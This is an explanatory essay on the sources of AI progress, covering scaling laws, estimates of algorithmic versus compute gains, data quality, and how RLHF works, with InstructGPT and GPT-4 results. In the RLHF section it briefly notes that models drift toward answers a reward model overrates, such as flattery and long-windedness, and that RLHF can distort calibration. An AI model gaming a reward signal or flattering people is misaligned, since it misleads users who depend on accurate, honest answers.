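Scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute, are part of the scale view's appeal. They predate GPT-2. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured error in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition as training sets grew. They found that it followed a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such patterns have held across six orders of magnitude of model size.

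A straight line relating performance to scale makes progress look automatic. Critics reply that researchers had to solve the problems that would have stopped models of each size, so the line may be straight because they kept finding solutions. Statistically controlling for compute can't settle this, because the largest models also use the most accumulated improvements in method. Giving old and new methods the same resources is a fairer test. When surveys of embedding methods, which turn images or text into lists of numbers for comparison, did this, much of the claimed progress disappeared. This supports phdead's side, at least in one subfield.

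Evidence is mixed on whether better models change the slope of the scaling lines. Hestness and colleagues found that better models shifted the line downward without making it steeper, which amounts to a fixed gain at every scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which treats scaling laws as a way of quantifying Sutton's lesson, holds that better architectures and training algorithms do make the lines steeper. If so, their benefit grows with scale, and it makes little sense to credit either these innovations or compute at the other's expense.

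The deeper objection is that researchers had to discover how to scale. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) describes scaling as "not an operation but a regime". Anyone can enlarge a small model, but for decades the results were usually disappointing. Scaling brings steady returns only when several things work together: a training objective that the model can't satisfy by a shortcut, data with ever finer detail to learn, an architecture through which signals pass without exploding or fading, a suitable optimizer, and the infrastructure to run it all.

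Each of these becomes harder with size. In a network with random weights, signals grow with the square root of the layer's width, so a layer a hundred times wider produces signals ten times as large unless this is corrected. Beren also describes a bug that leaks a little information about the next token into the model's input. A small model can't exploit the leak and trains normally, but a large one learns to use it to predict the token, and the run collapses for no visible reason. Even phdead's essay links to an account of Facebook's trouble training a model the size of GPT-3, two years after OpenAI had done it.

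On this reading, Sutton's lesson becomes that the methods that matter most are those that remove obstacles to using more compute, since compute keeps getting cheaper. The transformer is one such method. Diffusion might be another, because GANs are notoriously unstable in training, though Beren notes that diffusion has its own difficulties at scale.

This objection is right that scaling models was not easy and required invention, but it does less to undermine phdead's dates, because much of that invention happened before 2019 for language models. Many of the necessary techniques, such as the Adam optimizer and the shortcut connections that carry signals through deep networks, date from 2014 to 2016. Later ones, including reliable rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones, tend to be refinements.

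### Hooker's case against scaling

Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, rejects the scale explanation for the recent period as well. Hooker (2024) questioned whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, and she argues that it isn't in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found small models overtaking large ones throughout. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions, training on preferences, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict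 only pretraining error, and that performance on actual tasks is much less regular.

The usual reply is that a model's parameter count doesn't measure the compute used to train it. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, had already explained why models shrank after GPT-4. Once millions of people used them, the cost of running a model began to matter as much as the cost of training it, so developers trained smaller models on much more text. Training compute could therefore keep rising while model size stayed level or fell. Distillation also helped make models smaller, though, as with DistilBERT, the large model's compute should be included in the total.

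This reply works for only some of Hooker's examples. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations, assuming six per parameter per token. BLOOM was trained on 366 billion tokens and took about 4 × 10²³, so the smaller model used nearly twice as much compute. But Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and took almost 4 × 10²⁴, five times as much as Llama 3 8B, and still performed worse. Something other than compute made the difference there. Beren thinks the difference in comparisons like this is mostly due to data, because developers now select text close to the skills that people test, so a small model learns those skills before it runs out of capacity. phdead's side would count that as scale and data, while Hooker would count it as technique.

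Hooker's point about what scaling laws predict is widely accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point using GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it improved on technical measures about as much as the laws predict. In other respects, Hooker is closer to phdead than her conclusion suggests. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) describes her 2020 paper "The Hardware Lottery", which argued that ideas in AI often win because they suit the available chips. This is roughly phdead's account of the transformer. Hooker raised the $50 million for a company that bets on smaller, more adaptable models, so she has a commercial interest in her argument, just as the companies building the largest data centers have one in the opposite view.

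The leaderboard evidence is the weak point in her case. A leaderboard ranks finished models, which differ in pretraining text, length of training and post-training all at once. It can show that size alone doesn't decide the outcome, but not how much of a small model's advantage came from preference training and how much from better text.

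## How much of the gain in pretraining came from compute, data and model recipes

Leaderboard scores don't show how much compute, data and model recipes each contributed to a model's performance. To estimate this for pretraining, researchers have fitted statistical models to many published systems and trained small models themselves, changing one ingredient at a time. Their estimates differ by large factors, mostly because the studies assume different amounts of compute and test different things.

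### Compute-equivalent gain

Both kinds of study report compute-equivalent gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the term by comparing an old training method with a new one. If the old method takes C operations to reach some level of performance and the new one takes C / f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method takes 10²⁰ operations and the new one takes 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4. A laboratory's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by the gain. A laboratory that doubles its compute and also adopts this new method has eight times as much effective compute as before.

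The gain can vary with the compute budget, C. Most published figures give the gain at a single budget, and they can be safely applied to other budgets only if the gain stays the same. The gain is undefined when the old method levels off below the new one's performance, because no amount of compute would close the gap.

Studies of pretraining usually measure performance by loss, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 10 percent, and a loss of 5.3 to about half a percent. Loss can't fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable.

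### Estimates from published models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who gathered results for about 230 language models on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. They started from a scaling law that DeepMind published with Chinchilla:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. To account for progress in methods, Ho and colleagues assumed that each passing year has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the product of the two factors is the yearly gain in effective compute. Their preferred fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to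 14.3 months), a gain of roughly threefold a year.

Extrapolating this pace from 2014 to 2023 gives the much-quoted 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that they directly observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it contributed more than everything else even by this generous estimate. Using Shapley values, they attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to scaling and 5 to 40 percent to better methods. Methods matter most in the early comparisons. They account for 41 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, but only 7 percent from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. "Methods" here includes better-chosen text, which the fit can't distinguish from better use of the same text.

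Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a serious objection to this approach. Laboratories usually test a method on a small scale before deciding how much to spend on it, so their budgets aren't random. If laboratories with weak methods compensate by training on more data, data looks less useful than it is, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the bias runs the other way. In Whitfill's simulation, true progress of 45 percent a year could look like 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the bias.

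Some evidence suggests that the bias inflated the estimate. The exponent β, which describes how much additional data helps, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so if β is nine times too small, the estimated rate is about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues had already attributed the low exponent to the size of the models in their data.

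Because the gains compound, a ninefold cut in the rate shrinks the total by far more than ninefold. If the cut applied to the whole estimate, the gain over nine years would drop from 22,000-fold to about threefold. That is hard to believe, since the transformer alone beats its predecessor by more than that in controlled tests. Still, Anson Ho, the study's first author, accepted the point in an essay for Epoch AI and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

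Later estimates from published models haven't narrowed the range much. Those Ho reviews in the essay run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. Some of the underlying comparisons give absurd results. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, which implies a 244-million-fold gain per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, also directly compared models with similar budgets and found yearly improvements of 0.1 to 1.6 units on that scale.

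### Taking the model recipe apart

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers choose the budget. Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a procedure called ablation. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

The largest single gain, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalization (a step that keeps signals in a steady range) before each layer's calculation instead of after it. The AdamW optimizer was 1.67 times as efficient as plain gradient descent. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 percent difference.

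These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, they expected efficiency to fall 3.55-fold, but it fell only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. The old parts were designed to work together, so swapping them in one at a time makes each look worse than it was.

They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that dominated language modeling before 2017. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Including rough figures from other research for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76-fold, still a factor of 290 short of 22,000.

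### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing factor could come from the transformer itself, if its advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. In both families, the reducible part of the loss fell as a power law in compute, but it fell faster for the transformer. The exponent was 0.089 for a transformer with components from around 2017 and 0.067 for the LSTM.

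The difference compounds as compute grows. Ten times as much compute cuts the transformer's removable loss by 18.5 percent and the LSTM's by 14.3 percent. The LSTM needs about 21 times as much compute to get the same 18.5 percent cut. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's budget therefore roughly doubles its compute advantage over the LSTM, even with no change to the transformer itself.

Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at 77-fold for the budgets typical of 2017. They then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

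| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the old rule for dividing compute | 352x | 72% |
| Correction of that rule (Chinchilla) | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes together | 2.6x | 12% |

The Chinchilla correction depends on scale for a different reason, which is that it diverges from the rule it replaced as compute budgets grow. The earlier rule, from OpenAI's 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", put most additional compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, it made the model about 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger, while the Chinchilla paper, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", recommended enlarging both by the same factor. The two rules nearly agree at the budgets OpenAI used to derive its own. Later work traced the error in OpenAI's rule to the small size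 of the test models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

The 3.7 is a calculation that assumes developers followed the old rule until 2022. OpenAI didn't follow it exactly. For GPT-3's compute, Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule gives about 500 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion. The figure is still probably about right, because Ho and colleagues separately estimate a two- to fourfold gain for large models.

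If the reconstruction holds, much of the "algorithmic progress" after 2019 came from the transformer, introduced in 2017, which gave larger gains as compute budgets grew. This supports the view that scale drove progress in text prediction, at least if the transformer is counted as already available.

It also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the starting point. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, which is about how fast the budgets of notable models have grown. Measured against an LSTM, the model's compute-equivalent gain rises by 63 percent a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, which improves with compute at the same rate as the mixture-of-experts model, the gain stays at 2, so progress is zero. A steep curve measured from an LSTM therefore doesn't show that researchers are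 still finding improvements.

The main weakness of the estimate is how far it extrapolates. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and took around 10¹⁷ operations to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 budget is about a hundred thousand times larger. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the gap between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller than they measured. If they keep the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed at its measured value, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If they vary only the slope, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930.

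Better tuning could also shrink the gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10²² operations in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other, both well above the factor of 2 in the reconstruction.

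The match with the older estimate is also less close than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000 as covering 2012 to 2023 and find that their total falls short of it by a factor of 6.5, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. Eleven years of halving every eight months would give more than 90,000. The direction of the finding is better supported than its size, because other researchers had already seen transformers' lead over LSTMs grow in speech modeling.

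### Data against model recipes

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Beren Millidge had argued in 2025 that data was the larger part of what people call algorithmic progress, and he proposed testing this by training old and new model recipes on old and new datasets with equal compute. In September 2026 Patel and Han published almost exactly this experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's site.

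The researchers chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's Reddit-based collection with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They trained combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and searched at each budget for the best balance between model size and number of training tokens. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, rather than on loss, because loss favors models whose training data resembles the text used to measure it.

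At 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold compute-equivalent gain over the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the 2019 recipe. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

Because of that shortfall, the contributions of data and recipe depend on which is counted first, as those of ability and usability did in the earlier example. Someone who already has the 2025 data saves only another factor of 1.25 by adopting the 2025 recipe, since 12.0 × 1.25 is 15. Someone who already has the 2025 recipe saves a factor of about 4 by switching to the 2025 data. Data therefore accounts for 92 percent of the logarithmic gain if it is counted first and 52 percent if it is counted second, an average of 72 percent.

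Patel and Han nonetheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores across all 49 combinations. Both findings can be true, because their calculation adds points on a test while compute-equivalent gains multiply operations, and the two agree only if scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. The sum can also fit well across 49 combinations even if the newest recipe and the newest data together score lower than it predicts. They trained each combination only once, and at a smaller budget (3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations), so some of the disagreement may be noise. The 88 percent shows that recipes and datasets rarely depend on each other to work at all, but it doesn't justify multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

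The largest training run used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. This probably understates the benefit of the recipes, because several of the newer components exist to keep large runs stable or to handle long inputs. Patel and Han also tuned little besides the learning rate, and they think the recipe figures are more uncertain than the error bars show.

The advantage of better data, by contrast, may shrink as compute budgets grow. Heavy filtering helps small models, which can absorb only so much text, but it leaves less text to learn from. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. Its scaling fits suggest keeping the best 3 percent of the text at 10²⁰ operations and the best 30 percent at 10²³.

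In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on a fixed sample of 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text as often as it helped. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. Large models even benefited from added pages whose words were in random order, perhaps because such pages still show which words occur together. For a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw text could overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations. The largest training runs today use around 10²⁶ by Forethought's figure, so filtering should keep helping for some time, though perhaps by less than a factor of 12.

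The choice of tests matters at least as much. In the 500-model study, researchers selected web pages that resembled the practice questions of standard benchmarks. This gained 2.1 over the best earlier filter and 4.7 over the unselected collection, but it narrowed what the models could do. So some of what counts as data quality is similarity to the test. That would help explain why Patel and Han found a factor of 12 on multiple-choice questions, while Gundlach and colleagues, who measure text prediction, allow at most a factor of 3 for better data.

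A better score on a test can still be real progress, since people want models that answer questions. Ho gives another reason to take data seriously, which is that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from almost six years later, don't look different enough in design to explain anything like a millionfold gain in efficiency. Developers have also put enormous effort into their training text, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

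### A check against the cost of GPT-2

Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 at a six-hundredth of the cost, which allows a rough comparison based on a complete system. On a logarithmic scale, Byrnes's breakdown of that saving in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes 33 percent to better data (his factor of 8), 28 percent to cheaper hardware, 25 percent to better learning algorithms (his factor of 5) and 14 percent to tuned code.

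Byrnes guessed these factors to see whether a total of 600 was plausible, and says he didn't check them in detail. The hardware figure is based on outside estimates that chips deliver about 30 percent more arithmetic per dollar each year. The data factor may be large because nanochat trains on educational pages and the comparison uses tests of knowledge and reasoning.

His factors of 5 and 8 are about as close as could be expected to the separate gains of 3.7 and 12.0 that Patel and Han later measured. But he multiplies his two factors to get 40, while their joint gain, extrapolated to a seventh year, is about 24. Either the remaining factors are larger than he guessed, or nanochat uses improvements that the experiment left out. Nanochat borrows many tricks from a public contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible.

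### Compute against everything else

None of these experiments compares data and recipes with compute itself, but one can do so by combining their yearly gain with the growth in compute budgets. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and everything else improves by a factor of g, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.1 × g. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so everything else contributes ln g / (ln 4.1 + ln g) of the growth.

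| Yearly gain from everything except compute | Its share of logarithmic growth | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 24% | 76% |
| 3x | 44% | 56% |
| 10x | 62% | 38% |

The first row uses Patel and Han's joint gain, and the second uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The third uses Anson Ho's more recent best guess, which includes post-training. His 80 percent interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, which alone would move the share from 33 to 73 percent. The first row measures gains on easy questions at tiny budgets, the second gains in predicting text, and the third gains in general capability. Depending on which figure is used, respectable estimates can support the view that compute contributed most or the view that it contributed least.

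Even an exact figure wouldn't show what would have happened without one of the factors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model in which T is compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms therefore help only if there is enough compute to use them. If A and T both rise from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. The usual method is to divide capability by compute, which gives a tenfold improvement in algorithms and attributes half of the logarithmic growth to each factor. But if compute had stayed at 10, the same improvement in algorithms would have left capability at 100.

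But if compute had stayed at 10, better algorithms would have left capability at 100, whereas if algorithms had stayed at 10, more compute would have raised it to 1,000. The accounting gives the two factors equal shares even though removing them has very different effects. Real training is less extreme, but the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM also depends on compute. The accounting attributes that lead to factors other than compute, though much of it would disappear if budgets had stayed where they were in 2017.

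A logarithmic share also leaves out the effect of methods on investment, since companies would hardly have spent as much on LSTMs.

### What the measures leave out

For the debate about RLHF and diffusion, the largest limitation of these studies is that they test only pretrained models, using measures that could miss what RLHF improves. Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues measure how well a model predicts text. On that measure, RLHF could have a compute-equivalent gain of 1 or less, however much it improves a model's answers. Patel and Han's questions are closer to ordinary use, but their tasks score only whether a model chooses the right option, not whether its answer is clear, polite or well organized.

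Researchers can calculate gains from post-training by measuring performance on harder tasks. Ho's essay lists estimates from 2023 that usually put the gain from a single post-training technique at 5- to 30-fold, and a later estimate of about tenfold for early reasoning models on science and mathematics questions. Each estimate depends on the task. Forethought knows of no study that shows how these gains change with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues tried to show for pretraining. The gain may be undefined where post-training makes a model useful in a way that its base version would not be at any size.

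The language-model studies contain no evidence about diffusion. Neither does the image study by Erdil and Besiroglu, because it covers image recognition, and diffusion matters for image generation.

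## What RLHF changed in language models

RLHF starts with a pretrained base model, which predicts text well but often fails to answer a plain question. InstructGPT is still a good example of what RLHF adds, because Ouyang and colleagues described each stage and tested the model with and without RLHF. According to Lambert, their recipe became standard for a few years.

### How RLHF works

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. OpenAI's contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 trained on them much as it had trained on web pages. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the full set 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting answers it hadn't seen, but people increasingly preferred its output.

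Writing good answers is slow, and choosing between answers is easier. So the fine-tuned model next produces several answers to the same prompt, and a labeler ranks them. OpenAI's labelers did this for about 33,000 prompts, ranking four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs each.

These rankings train the reward model. It is a language model whose final layer outputs one number, the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, instead of probabilities for the next token. To connect rewards with choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which closely resembles the formula behind chess ratings:

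P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If y_w is the answer that the labeler preferred and y_l the one that lost, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 0.2 and answer B a score of 0.5, and the labeler prefers A. A's score minus B's is −0.3, so the predicted chance that the labeler prefers A is 43 percent, and the loss is 0.85. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If they reach 0.8 and −0.2, the difference is 1.0, the predicted chance is 73 percent and the loss drops to 0.31. Disagreement among labelers limits how far apart the scores move. If three in four prefer A, the loss is lowest at a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding ten to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between scores.

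OpenAI's reward models predicted labelers' choices 72 percent of the time, about as often as two labelers agreed with each other. Accuracy depends heavily on how close the two answers are in quality. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the answer the labeler preferred in 81 percent of pairs where the labeler saw a significant difference, but in only 55 percent where the labeler saw almost none.

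In the last stage, which gives the method its name, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes small steps. It tries to maximize

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model it started from would have given it. The average runs over prompts and over the model's own answers. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. (Its average is β times a quantity called the KL divergence.)

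The penalty is small for any one token but adds up over an answer. OpenAI set β, the penalty's weight, to 0.02. An answer of 200 tokens, each twice as probable as before, would lose 0.02 × 200 × ln 2, or about 2.8 points. That is a large loss, since a lead of 1.1 points is enough to win three comparisons out of four. Without a penalty, the model can drift toward answers that the reward model scores too highly. Lambert lists long-windedness and flattery among the usual results. Ouyang and colleagues got poor answers with β at both 0 and 2.

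InstructGPT's objective had one more term, which kept the model practicing on ordinary pretraining text while it learned from the rewards.

This mathematics bears directly on whether RLHF can add abilities. Leaving out the pretraining term, the best possible solution to the objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. RLHF therefore reweights answers that the starting model could already give, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. That sounds like a proof that RLHF is only elicitation, but the limit is weak. Neural networks give almost nothing a probability of exactly zero, and with β at 0.02 one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. The practical limit is sampling, since the model learns only from answers it happens to produce. OpenAI's training run produced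 256,000 of them. An answer that the starting model would give once in a billion tries would probably never have come up, unless training had first made it more likely through a series of smaller improvements.

### The InstructGPT experiment

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, judged the answers. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The test prompts came from OpenAI customers whose prompts were not in the training data. About 57 percent of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18 percent asked for classification or answers to questions.

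This setup could favor InstructGPT in two ways. Customers had typed the prompts into early versions of InstructGPT, so the prompts were already written as instructions, and the judges had helped produce the training data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3, and with judges who had produced no training data, and the results hardly changed.

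The preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over the full-size GPT-3 is the famous result, but comparisons between models of the same size are more informative about RLHF itself. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT's answers beat those of:

- plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time;
- GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt 71 percent of the time (two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt);
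- GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning only 73 percent of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these percentages into leads of 1.73, 0.90 and 1.02 points. By this rough measure, a good prompt closed nearly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and supervised fine-tuning closed about two fifths of it. Labelers' ratings put the fine-tuned model somewhat ahead of the prompted one, which is consistent with these estimates given their margins of error. RLHF added the rest, so it contributed most to labelers' preference for InstructGPT, but a good part of the improvement was possible without it.

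Some examples in the paper make it clearer what the labelers were reacting to. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Asked what a list was for in a piece of code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, though on repeated tries it answered the question about half the time. InstructGPT gave an explanation that wasn't quite correct. Over 96 percent of the data for InstructGPT's further training was in English and very little of it was about code, so the model probably learned at this stage to do what a prompt asks, and this carried over to the French and programming it already knew.

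All this took little compute. Supervised fine-tuning used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations) and reinforcement learning used 60, while pretraining GPT-3 had used 3,640. Together, the two stages used less than 2 percent as much compute as pretraining, not counting the reward model or the labelers' work, so measuring progress by compute spent would give RLHF very little weight.

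### Whether RLHF was worth a hundredfold increase in size

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make language models helpful than making them 100 times larger, at least on the kinds of tasks their customers brought. The comparison has traveled widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness as a measure of what RLHF had achieved, and he kept the qualification that it was about human raters' preferences. Without that qualification the claim is false, as the scores in the same paper make plain. These are results on public tests. The prompts contained no worked examples, except on TruthfulQA, where they included six sample questions with answers:

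| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | Supervised fine-tuning only, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 34.3 |
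| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 19.3 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 68.9 |

On HellaSwag, the small InstructGPT scored the same as an untuned model of its own size and 23 points below the large GPT-3, so RLHF did not make up for having fewer parameters on that test. On the reading tests and translation, the tuned models did worse than untuned models of the same size. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax.

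The losses would have been larger without the continued training on pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues left it out, the large model's scores fell to 43.7 on SQuAD and 24.2 on translation. Some of the remaining loss seems to come from format, since the large InstructGPT matches GPT-3 on SQuAD and comes within two points of it on DROP when the prompt includes a few worked examples. It stays about three points behind on translation.

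Even as a statement about preferences, "100 times" is only the ratio between the largest and smallest models in the experiment, rounded down. The largest GPT-3 was less preferred than the smallest tuned model, so nobody knows how big an untuned model would have had to be to match the tuned one. There may be no such size, in which case the compute-equivalent gain of RLHF on this measure would be undefined.

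Preferences are also a poor measure of difficulty. If one model does the task adequately and the other doesn't attempt it, the first wins, and a request for five ideas to revive one's enthusiasm for a career doesn't need most of what a 175-billion-parameter model has learned. Judges can also prefer an answer for reasons other than its being right. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues comment that the pumpkin would very likely explode, and suspect that the model hedges because they had told labelers to reward modesty about what one knows. (GPT-3's answer was that pumpkins are strong magnets.)

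TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, is the exception in the table. The large InstructGPT scored 69 percent and the supervised model 27 percent, hardly more than GPT-3, so nearly all of the gain came from the RLHF stage. These scores come from an automatic grader; human graders found a smaller improvement, roughly a doubling. The increase in true answers can be called a gain in ability, though RLHF may only have changed which answer the model repeats, since web training data usually contains both the misconception and the correction.

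### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and RLHF versions of a much stronger model on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, most of them written for people. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability at exams came mainly from pretraining.

Both the base model and the RLHF version saw a prompt with worked examples in the format of the exam, so the base model didn't have to guess what kind of answer was expected. This deliberately removed most of the difference in usability, leaving something close to a pure test of ability. OpenAI couldn't compare the two versions on equal terms for essays and other free responses, because its method of collecting those answers relied on the model following instructions. The result therefore covers knowledge and reasoning that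 multiple-choice questions can test, but not writing, where people have made the largest claims for RLHF.

OpenAI's results on TruthfulQA repeat the pattern from InstructGPT. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the big improvement came after RLHF. However, OpenAI hadn't checked whether any of the test questions had got into the RLHF data.

Post-training made GPT-4's calibration considerably worse on multiple-choice questions, where the base model had been very well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 percent are right.

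This damage to calibration is unsurprising given the RLHF objective. A model minimizes its pretraining loss by giving accurate probabilities, but RLHF rewards it for concentrating probability on whatever scores best. Suppose a base model gives answer B 60 percent and answer C 40 percent, and B earns 0.1 more reward. With β at 0.02, the ideal solution multiplies B's odds by e^5, or about 148, raising its probability to over 99 percent. The model still picks the same answer, so its exam score doesn't change, but its probabilities no longer indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Real training stops well short of that extreme.

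*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes this as the general pattern, but its evidence for RLHF's effect is OpenAI's report. It adds two other causes. Tuned models are more confident in an answer when the chat format presents it as their own, and most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers end up training models to guess.

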